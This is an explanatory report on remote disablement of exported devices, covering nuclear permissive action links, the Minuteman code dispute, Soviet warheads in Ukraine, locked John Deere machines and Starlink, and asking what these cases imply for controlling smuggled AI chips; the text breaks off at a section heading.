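# Remote disablement of exported weapons and machinery, and what it teaches about controlling AI chips

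## Remote disablement and why it is proposed for AI chips

Remote disablement means stopping or degrading a device from a distance after delivery. Whoever holds the control can send the device a command, or withhold a permission or service it needs. Manufacturers have built such controls into tractors, satellite terminals and machine tools, and the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with locks that prevent arming without the right code. Press reports tend to call any feature of this kind a kill switch. Researchers and some governments are now considering the same idea for the chips that train and run AI systems, and for the machines that make those chips, because the United States restricts who may buy the most advanced chips but large numbers of them reach China anyway.

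### AI chips and the rules on exporting them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. The best known come from the American company Nvidia and descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that draw images in video games. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the US rules target specialised parts such as Nvidia's H100 rather than ordinary gaming cards. Analysts convert older and newer chips into "H100-equivalents" to add them up.

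One such chip has little strategic importance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so one chip running at full speed would take about 300 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about 12 days. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so both times would be longer.

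The need for large numbers of chips also makes them easier to govern than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Ansari (2026) gives three reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and regulators can count computing operations as a rough measure of capability.

The US Department of Commerce runs the restrictions through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports to China of chips above certain performance limits, and a year later it tightened those limits. The requirement also covers re-exports, so a company in Malaysia that lawfully bought a rack of servers needs American permission to send it on to China. In April 2025 Commerce imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had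 designed to fit under the limits, but it relented in July. In January 2026 BIS allowed case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this rule could admit as many as a million chips. By early December 2026 BIS had issued a further interim rule, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) places within a wider American escalation over Chinese access to chips.

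### How many chips get through

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, meaning the movement of an exported item to a user or country that its licence does not allow. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, told lawmakers that diversion was happening. "It's a fact," he said, according to Quartz. Evidence since then supports Kessler. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual pattern, in which a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

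Advocates most often quote an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group, values at $5–7 billion. The estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) gave it as the median of a model whose results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and warned that it was not a count of confirmed cases.

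Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a later and higher estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI blended two estimates, with medians of 530,000 and 700,000. For the first, it added up public allegations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for claims that may be false and up for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each was likely to sell. The 660,000 is not directly comparable with the 140,000, because the first figure counts H100-equivalents over two years and the second counts physical chips in one year. In physical chips, Epoch AI estimates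 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025.

The weakest input is the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch AI's analysts assumed a median of 25%, based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. The final range is wide largely because of that guess.

Other evidence is narrower but independent. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, though differences in how customs agencies classify goods could also contribute. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities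 and institutes. These totals are small, but C4ADS counted only what documents explicitly named. Nanos and colleagues give a much larger estimate, saying their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China.

The largest prosecution concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker of steering about $2.5 billion of servers to a front buyer in Southeast Asia during 2024 and 2025 (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They allege that at least $510 million of these servers went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, who they say bought servers for customers in China and for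 Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The co-founder is awaiting trial, the manager and Shao are fugitives, and all of these claims remain allegations.

The new charge means that Epoch AI's table of diversion cases may count some servers twice. Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for about 250,000 of the table's 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch's analysts had treated the two cases as unconnected. Any such double counting would not affect the estimate from the Chinese side.

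The same route appears in smaller cases. Fortune (2026) described a Florida prosecution in which a sham property company allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia before police stopped two further attempts.

### Where an export control stops

A licence rule applies at the moment of sale. The exporter must ask who the buyer is and where the goods are going, and a false answer is a crime. After the sale, the regulator has few ways to check who has the goods or where they are. Ansari observes that the chip rules assume users can be verified after the sale and diversion through third countries can be detected, but provide no means of doing either. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

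Inspection is the traditional remedy, but the Supermicro case shows how it can fail. Prosecutors say that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors, then reused some of them for a Department of Commerce inspection. Criminal law applies even later, and to people, who may flee, rather than to the hardware. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China.

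Remote disablement would extend export controls past the sale by building them into the chip. A chip that stopped working in the wrong hands would be worth less to a smuggler's customer, even if the smuggler was never caught. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A control that responds to location would not stop the remote use, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese customer is still at its declared location.

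### Four steps, and the difference between finding and stopping

Every remote disablement mechanism has four steps. It must check the device's identity, its location or whether it has been tampered with. A person or a fixed rule must decide whether the result is acceptable. The evidence and the decision often come from different places, so the parties must communicate. Finally, the mechanism must stop the device, slow it down or erase the secret keys it needs.

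Locking a stolen phone involves all four steps. The owner notices the loss, decides to lock the phone, and sends the order through the maker's servers, and the phone's software locks the screen. A mechanism is only as reliable as its weakest step. In the Supermicro case, the inspectors were looking at replica servers, so any later step would have failed, however well built. Electronic sensing can prevent this failure because modern AI chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement that proves a chip's identity to a distant party, which a hollow replica cannot do.

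A government can stop after the first three steps. It then learns that a chip has been diverted and responds by ordinary means, such as investigating, prosecuting, or refusing the next shipment. Public debate often confuses the power to detect a diverted chip with the power to disable it. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's products in 2025, the company replied that its chips contain no kill switches and argued against building any. Transformer points out that location checks don't require a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act, a US bill on detecting diverted chips, does not call for one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the bill for the same reason.

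Nvidia's objection still has some force, because tracking and disabling raise the same commercial problem for the company, which is whether foreign customers will trust its chips. Customers who cannot inspect a chip's internal software must take the seller's word that its location-reporting channel will never be used to shut it down. But AI Frontiers notes that automatic "geofencing", which would deactivate or limit a chip outside approved territory, may require more extensive hardware changes than a location check. A mistaken shutdown would also do more harm than a mistaken report of diversion, because it would stop a data centre rather than prompt an inspection.

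### When the connection fails

Remote disablement has two basic designs, which behave in opposite ways when messages stop arriving. A device with a stop command works until it receives an order to stop, so a thief can keep using a stolen phone by never letting it connect. A device with a permission lock works only after it receives a valid code or licence. If the phone needed a new licence from its maker every month, it would stop working for the thief when the licence ran out. It would also stop working for an owner on a long voyage without a connection, because a missed renewal doesn't show whether the phone was stolen or just out of contact.

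| Event | Permission lock | Stop command |
|---|---|---|
| The device goes offline | It stops when its current licence expires | It keeps working |
| The controller's servers fail | All devices stop as their licences expire | All devices keep working, including stolen ones |
| Someone forges a message | A false licence keeps a diverted device running | A false command stops an honest owner's device |

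A shorter licence limits smugglers more but leaves lawful operators more exposed to failures in the licensing system. If a chip renews a 30-day licence every day, a lawful operator can keep working through a failure of about 29 days, and a smuggler gets at most 30 days of use after the last renewal. A two-day licence would cut the smuggler's use to at most two days, but a weekend outage at the licensing office could stop every customer's chips worldwide. Stop commands avoid that danger but are mostly ineffective against anyone who keeps a chip off the network.

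### Three tests

Mechanisms as different as a nuclear code lock and a tractor's software can be judged by the same three tests. The first is reliability, which means that the device stops when it should and only then. Even a low rate of wrongful stops matters, because lawful devices far outnumber diverted ones. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. If a mechanism fitted to all of them wrongly stopped 1% of the lawful ones, it would idle more than 200,000, or nearly one for every three smuggled chips, even if it also stopped every smuggled chip.

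A spoof-resistant control rejects a false identity, location or state. How hard this is to achieve depends on who is trying to deceive it. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, well-funded private groups and nation-states, and argues that no one should expect hardware to defeat all three. He proposes a lower standard, borrowed from nuclear inspection, that interference should leave evidence an inspector can find. This standard works well for detection but less well for disablement, because a chip can keep running after someone breaks its lock, even if the tampering leaves evidence.

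Political credibility means that others believe the holder will use the control as stated. Smugglers and their customers have to believe that the holder will switch chips off, and lawful buyers have to believe that it won't do so in a trade dispute or at the whim of a later government. Transformer reports a worry that foreign governments would distrust even chips that only report their location, and might turn to the Chinese supplier Huawei despite its weaker products. Such buyers have reason to be cautious, because the US government changed its policy on which Nvidia chips China may have three times between April 2025 and January 2026. A buyer installing hardware that will be used for several years has to guess what will count as diversion by the end of that period.

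## Code locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has been locking equipment that it places within other people's reach since the early 1960s, when it began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs). A PAL is a lock that opens only with the right code. The code can be kept at a headquarters on another continent, and whoever holds it controls the weapon from there, even if a soldier is standing next to the bomb.

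### Why the United States built the locks

In the 1950s American planners feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe but lacked the political support for a standing army large enough to stop one. They relied on nuclear weapons instead and stationed many of them with NATO allies. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists artillery shells, land mines and anti-aircraft missiles among them. Under US law only the president could authorise their use, but allied crews flew some of the planes and manned some of the missiles that carried them.

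American control of these weapons was sometimes weak. Around the end of 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By the usual account, which is vague on details, they found a plane at a German airfield loaded with usable nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry guarding it with a carbine. They asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

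Congress pressed for better control. President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

Kennedy gave the order in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), and most of the reasoning is in an attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty:

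- stop a deranged individual
- meet the legal and political requirement of American control
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it

He thought the available hardware would probably stop deranged individuals and would deter troops from unauthorised use. It could not fully protect a seized weapon without further work on weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. A seized weapon is the closest parallel to a smuggled AI chip, because both are already in the wrong hands when the lock has to work.

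Wiesner estimated the cost of five programmes. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. It would cost $2.9 million, and installation would be complete by June 1963. The widest covered every nuclear weapon that the United States had assigned to allied forces or committed to NATO in Europe, including those based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost $23.4 million and be complete by August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest on June 6, 1962. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work in the top class of government priorities.

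Progress was slower than that ranking suggests. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs in 1974, when the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over them. In 1981, half of the PALs in service were still mechanical combination locks.

The US military caused part of the delay by strongly opposing the locks. Officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. They came round because locked weapons could be stationed nearer the front, where a Soviet unit might capture one but could not use it. Grant Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, finds it ironic that a safety measure helped to spread the weapons more widely. Similarly, a government that trusts a lock on AI chips may approve sales that it would otherwise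 refuse. If the lock then fails, more chips will be in the wrong hands than if nobody had built it.

### The always/never conflict

A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. Most measures that serve one of these aims weaken the other, a tension specialists call the always/never conflict.

When Wiesner proposed the locks, some people worried that hardware developed in a hurry would make the weapons less dependable. He replied that the equipment was simple and that the real risk was in communication, since a weapon would not work if its combination never arrived from headquarters. He suggested that in an emergency, headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapon as ready to use as it was before the lock was installed. The same lock could therefore give strong protection or almost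 none, depending on who knew the combination.

Elliott describes a general trade-off in who holds the codes. If one command centre holds them all, an enemy who destroys it or cuts its communications may make the whole stockpile useless. Giving the codes to officers further down the chain makes a leak more likely.

The US Navy long avoided PALs on its submarines. Messages reach a submerged submarine very slowly, no foreign troops share custody of the missiles, and a launch already needs the cooperation of most of the crew. According to Bellovin, the Navy had added a control system for submarine missiles by 1997.

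The conflict becomes sharper once a war has started. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes the use of the codes in a limited nuclear strike. The president's order carries an unlock code that unlocks only the chosen missiles. But a president who is about to board a helicopter and fears losing contact has reason to unlock more. The widest option is a universal unlock code, which would let crews launch all of their weapons without further proof of presidential approval.

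If the fighting then pauses, missiles that can be unlocked in minutes may take weeks to relock. The National Security Agency has to issue new codes, and couriers have to carry them with the associated equipment to every base and submarine. Changing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines may need weeks to return to port. Licences that expire automatically would avoid this delay.

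### What is public about the mechanism

Governments keep the workings of PALs secret, but published accounts agree on how the locks developed. The earliest were mechanical combination locks. In the early 1960s the United States introduced electromechanical switches that accepted a four-digit code from a handheld device. Because these switches allowed unlimited attempts, Elliott concludes that they could stop a rogue officer with little time but not an adversary who had stolen the weapon. Later versions used codes of up to six digits and limited the number of wrong entries.

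The limit on attempts did more for security than the extra digits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and a thief with unlimited attempts could try them all. If the lock allowed ten attempts (an invented figure, since the real one is not public), a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of opening it.

By Elliott's account, PALs became much more capable in the 1980s. Newer types accept several codes, so headquarters can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. They also accept training codes, which make the weapon respond as if it were armed without arming it. The longest codes have twelve digits. These PALs can also disable the warhead. According to a source Elliott cites, the owner can trigger this remotely, which would give these weapons a stop command as well as a permission lock.

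A thief might also ignore the code and attack the weapon itself. In 1961, engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory decided to try to make a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL, rather than attempt an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In later weapons the lock lies deep inside, under a skin that detects tampering, and the PAL may respond to a breach by disabling the weapon, much as some commercial security hardware erases its keys. Neither the thief nor the owner can then use the weapon until a factory has rebuilt it.

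Bellovin went further than most outsiders in trying to work out the rest. He had never held a security clearance, and he relied on library books, technical papers from the Sandia weapons laboratory and freedom-of-information requests. He presents as established the history of the codes, the permanent lockout after too many wrong entries, and the fact that early PALs could be bypassed with difficulty. He suspects that a PAL blocks something every weapon of its type needs in order to fire, and that newer models use encryption to do so, but he labels these ideas as hypotheses. He concluded, "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work".

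A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said that Kennedy's order had led the agency to invent public key cryptography, the mathematics on which a chip's signed attestation now depends. Bellovin obtained the declassified order and found no mention of public key cryptography. His narrower guess is that the agency invented digital signatures because it needed to prove who had sent an arming code, but he has no document that confirms this.

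The public evidence that the newest PALs are hard to bypass is similarly thin. Bellovin writes that bypassing them does not appear possible, and he quotes a weapons designer who compared doing so to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Designers know their own work best, but they also have reason to praise it, and no outsider has published a test of these locks.

### The Minuteman codes

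The best-known failure of a nuclear code lock involved the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the US Air Force has kept in underground silos since 1962. Crews launch it from a bunker some miles away. Nobody broke the lock, which was in the launch system rather than in the warhead. Officials hesitated over the lock at first, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision until a feasibility report was ready.

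Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, later said that he had personally seen to the installation of the locks and thought them essential. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, told him that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had installed the locks but set them all to eight zeros. According to Blair, the launch checklist told crews to make sure that no other digit had been dialled in. Blair (2004) reports in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." In Blair's view, SAC did this because it worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might delay an authorised one.

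The Air Force denied the story ten years later, after press reports revived it and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The Air Force wrote that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the denial, relying on *Foreign Policy*, whose reporters had seen the letter.

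Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 operating manual for the missile shows the panel with its eight dials at zero and instructs crews to keep them there under normal conditions. Its launch checklist has a step for turning a switch but none for entering a code. The 1978 edition is the first to instruct crews to insert an unlock code. Between the two editions, SAC carried out a programme called Rivet Save, which its official history for 1977 describes. The programme removed the enabling code from the launch centres and fitted new panels that worked only after the crew had received a code in the launch order.

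The two sides may partly be arguing about different things. Dials resting at zero do not alone prove that the code was all zeros, and the official history says only that the launch centre had held an enabling code. Either way, before 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles with nothing from outside the bunker, so the lock gave no remote control. Blair's evidence that crews needed nothing from outside is strong because it comes from the service that disputes his account. The denial, as he describes it, did not mention the 1977 change.

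Blair's 2004 column said that SAC activated the lock after his own letters to the Air Force and a 1977 article on terrorist threats to nuclear sites. The official history he quoted in 2015 attributes the change to SAC's own wish to save money by using fewer crews. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. The officers could then no longer watch each other at all times, as the two-person rule required, and SAC activated the lock to replace that safeguard.

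The weakness lay in the organisation that set the codes rather than in the engineering, because the organisation saw the locks as an obstacle to its main task. Anyone who inspected the bunkers would have found the locks in place, and a secretary of defense believed for decades that they worked. Chip makers could have a similar motive to undermine a lock if their customers dislike it, so a regulator relying on one would have to check who holds the codes and how they use them, as well as whether the hardware is present.

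### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left some 30,000 nuclear warheads spread across several new states. More than 4,500 of them were in Ukraine, which made its arsenal the third largest in the world. About 2,900 of Ukraine's warheads were tactical weapons, meant for use on the battlefield. The long-range force included 130 missiles with six warheads each and 46 with ten, a total of 1,240 warheads, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*. It also included 44 bombers with more than a thousand cruise missiles. Moscow kept the authority to launch the weapons in Ukraine.

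It is less clear how far coded locks were responsible for that. In 1971 the United States offered its PAL technology to the Soviet Union, which declined. Bellovin reports that the Soviets preferred to have people watch each other, with the military, the KGB security service and a political officer sharing control. But Mariana Budjeryn, whose book *Inheriting the Bomb* is the fullest history of the case, suggests that there were PALs on the weapons in Ukraine. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) is a journal forum on the book in which scholars and diplomats accept that Moscow controlled the long-range missiles but disagree about much else.

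Polina Sinovets doubts that the tactical weapons had PALs. A Russian general who headed the defence ministry's nuclear directorate said Russian forces were not fully equipped with them until 1993. Some people alleged that any field commander could use a tactical weapon. Nobody ever confirmed this, but Moscow could not be certain it was false. Sinovets thinks this uncertainty explains why Russia hurried to take the weapons home. When Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the transfers in early 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they stood. The transfers resumed, and the last tactical weapons left Ukraine by May.

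The long-range weapons stayed longer. Under agreements made in December 1991, the leaders of the four states that had nuclear weapons would decide jointly on any launch, over a special telephone line. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, allegedly signed a secret decree that let him act alone in an emergency. The Ukrainians wanted a "blocking button" that would let their president veto a launch from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, told the country's Defence Council that engineers could not add one without Russian consent. Ukraine could neither fire the missiles nor reliably prevent Moscow from firing them. In Budjeryn's account, Kravchuk could only hope that the general in command would consult him before a launch.

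People who were there remember it differently. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations, recalls Ukrainian officials saying that no missile would fly from Ukraine without Kravchuk's order as well. They also told him that only Ukrainian personnel guarded the stored warheads. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this. They had trusted the guards because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces.

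Other evidence suggests that loyalty mattered as much as codes. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes an official US history according to which the preplanned launch codes "remained in the rocket army's underground command and control centers". That army had its headquarters in Vinnytsia, Ukraine. If at least some of the codes were on Ukrainian soil, Moscow's control depended on officers continuing to obey it.

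In the early 1990s, senior Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine was working hard to take control of its nuclear weapons by breaking the codes, especially those on its cruise missiles and bombs, and would succeed in six months to a year. This estimate may be unreliable because it came from one side of the dispute, and because TIME wrote in the same report that there was little doubt Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, which turned out to be wrong.

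Budjeryn's research suggests otherwise. In the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, she says that the Ukrainians who wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent were "very few and very marginal", and that Russian voices encouraged the opposite impression. The Defence Council meeting of April 1992 dealt mainly with the safety, cost and timing of disarmament, and the experts barely touched on control. However, Sinovets interviewed Kravchuk in 2016 and came away thinking that he had been interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent.

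Even a full set of codes would not have given Ukraine a lasting arsenal. It depended on Russia to service the warheads and the 130 older missiles, which contained highly toxic substances. TIME reported that Ukraine had stopped Russian engineers from doing routine maintenance, and that the Russians feared the missiles were deteriorating. Ukraine also lacked the nuclear fuel cycle that an independent programme would need. It had some leverage because a Ukrainian factory maintained missiles deployed in Russia. The chief designer at the bureau that designed the newer missiles proposed trading this work for Russian servicing.

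Ukraine, Russia and the United States reached a settlement in January 1994, the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In exchange for the uranium in them, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors, and the United States would pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits it to having no nuclear weapons. In return Russia, Britain and the United States gave it security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia broke its assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022.

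If the Russian officers' estimate was right, a determined effort would have broken the codes within a year. Reaching a settlement took two years and removing the last warhead took four and a half, so the codes could have achieved little alone. Ukraine gave up the weapons because it faced American and Russian pressure, needed money and recognition, and had mostly wanted to be rid of them since 1990. The locks may have helped by making it harder for Ukraine to decide to keep the weapons after all. The weapons still had value to Ukraine, which obtained fuel, funding and security promises for warheads that it could not fire.

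### How far the comparison reaches

There is no public case of anyone capturing a weapon with a PAL and either defeating the lock or trying hard and failing. Ukraine comes closest, but it is a poor test because historians disagree about which weapons had locks and have found little sign that anyone seriously tried to open them. The claim that PALs prove hardware can resist a capable state therefore rests on the designers' confidence in the locks.

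The conditions are also very different for chips. States own nuclear weapons and keep them behind fences and guards, which an attacker has to get past before reaching the lock. Chips go to private buyers, who can work on them undisturbed in their own buildings for years. And the world has millions of AI chips, while the whole Soviet arsenal had some 30,000 warheads.

Attackers can practise on chips because there are so many of them. A thief with a single warhead may ruin it at the first mistake, but a laboratory trying to defeat a chip lock could buy a hundred chips and destroy them all in the attempt. That would cost around $4 million to $5 million at the prices implied by the lobbying group's estimate for 2024, which is very little compared with a smuggling trade worth billions. A method that worked on one chip would probably work on others of the same design.

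The US government can accept a PAL that disables a warhead when it detects possible tampering, because the government owns the warhead, has others, and runs the factory that can repair it. A chip that reacted the same way to a technician's error would destroy a customer's property. Engineers would have to make the chip tolerate more interference, which would give an attacker more opportunity to tamper with it.

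A lock on AI chips can be useful even if it sometimes fails. A nuclear lock must hold every time, because a single working stolen warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people. A smuggler's customer needs thousands of chips, so a lock that stopped most of them from working, or made each one expensive to unlock, would still reduce what the customer could do.

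## Stopping machines over a network: stolen tractors and satellite terminals

Unlike the nuclear locks, two commercial controls have been used publicly against a hostile army, both during Russia's war in Ukraine. In spring 2022, someone remotely locked farm machines that Russian troops had taken from a dealer in an occupied city. In February 2026, the American company SpaceX cut off Russian units that were using smuggled terminals to reach its satellite internet service, Starlink. An AI chip is more like the farm machines, which had to be stopped by a lock inside them, than the terminals, which SpaceX could stop by refusing them service.

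### The machines from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, in south-eastern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over several weeks they emptied a dealership there run by Agrotek, which sells machines made by the American company John Deere. According to CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, published on May 1, they first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. They moved some to a nearby village and hauled others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, a Russian republic in the Caucasus. GPS receivers on the machines last showed them in the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves tried to start the harvesters but could not.

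CNN's contact did not say who had locked the machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment and The Washington Times (2022) credited the dealership, Babel's *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya* credited "the owners", and Entrepreneur credited John Deere. All four relied on CNN. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* pointed out at the time that the reports did not identify who sent the lock command. It was most likely the dealership, since it had lost the machines, but nobody has confirmed this.

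The rest of the story is almost as thinly sourced. CNN attributed it to a Ukrainian businessman in the area, whom it did not name for safety reasons. Camera footage of one of the trucks, painted with the white "Z" of the Russian invasion force, supports the account of the theft. But the account of the lock depends on the businessman alone, who was in Melitopol and must have learned secondhand what happened in Chechnya.

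No report appears to have established whether the machines ever ran again. The contact told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and that the thieves could make some money from spare parts even if the consultants failed. Ukraine was already the usual source of hacked software for Deere machines, according to Hackaday's *For once the long arm of John Deere presses the right button* (2022), so people had defeated some of the company's software locks before the theft.

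The Melitopol case is therefore evidence that a remote lock can delay a thief, but not of how long the delay lasts. A delay may be useful because farmers need a combine harvester for only a few weeks a year, so a thief locked out for one summer loses a season's use. Delay also hurts the buyer of a smuggled AI chip, because newer chips soon make it less competitive.

### What a remote lock needs

Software helps start and run a modern tractor, so whoever controls the software has some control over the tractor from anywhere. Older tractors will run for anyone who puts fuel in them. Techdirt's *No, Software-Bricked Tractors Thwarting Russian Looters Is Not A Sign* makes this point while criticising Deere, whose restrictions on repair had angered farmers long before the war.

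A remote lock works only if the machine has a controller that can receive an order and carry it out. In a subscription contract covering Ukraine and Russia, among other countries, John Deere (2018) describes a connection made up of hardware on the machine, software, and a "telematic" service that exchanges data with the machine over a wireless link. Dealers sell these systems. Because the contract covers Russia, the service may have kept working there, which could explain why the stolen machines still reported their positions after they crossed the border.

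The operator must also know which machine to stop. This was easy in Melitopol, because the dealer knew its own stock and the theft was obvious. It would be much harder with smuggled chips, because Nvidia would not know which of the chips it sold to a distributor in Malaysia had gone on to China.

Finally, somebody must be willing to send the order. Agrotek had lost nearly $5 million of stock and had nothing to gain by leaving it working. A chip maker has less reason to act, because the smuggler's front company has usually paid in full. Disabling the chips would bring the maker no money and might frighten other customers, so a government would probably have to require it. Sellers may also disable machines for reasons unrelated to theft. Business Report's *Ukrainians remotely control stolen farm equipment* notes that Deere had previously used the same software to deactivate machines in China,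 reportedly over "financial terms", so buyers have reason to ask what else a seller might use a lock for.

A stop command cannot reach a machine that is offline, but if it arrives before the connection fails, the controller can store it and keep the machine locked with no further contact. Remote locking therefore depends on the owner noticing the theft and sending the command while the machine is still online. In Melitopol the theft took weeks and the machines were transmitting their positions, so the owner had plenty of time.

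A permission lock would remove this race, but fields often have poor mobile coverage, so the lock might stop an honest farmer's machine mid-harvest. Some machine tools lock themselves without a connection when someone moves them, but that would not suit a machine built to drive around.

### How Russian units came to use Starlink

Starlink customers connect to a network of satellites in low orbit through a small dish called a terminal. Ukraine's armed forces have acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals since 2022, according to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026). The forces use them to direct drones, gather intelligence and communicate where no other secure network exists.

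SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. Smugglers brought terminals in through third countries and registered them in the names of front men, much as AI chips reach China through shell companies. TechSpot describes a black market in Central Asia. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian troops were using Starlink at fixed positions by the end of 2023 and widely by 2025. The Washington Times (2026) puts the number of Russian terminals in the thousands.

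SpaceX could not use location alone to cut off Russian troops along the front without also cutting off Ukrainian ones, because the two armies' units were working a few kilometres apart. The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* reports that SpaceX blocked service inside Russia but left it on across much of occupied Ukraine, partly at Kyiv's request. A chip lock that responds only to location would have a similar limit wherever lawful and unlawful users work in the same place.

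Drones made the problem urgent. Late in 2025, a Russian special unit called Rubikon began using Starlink video links to hit moving vehicles on the main Ukrainian supply road in the western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On January 26, 2026, a drone guided through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours, which Khimich calls the turning point.

### The registration list

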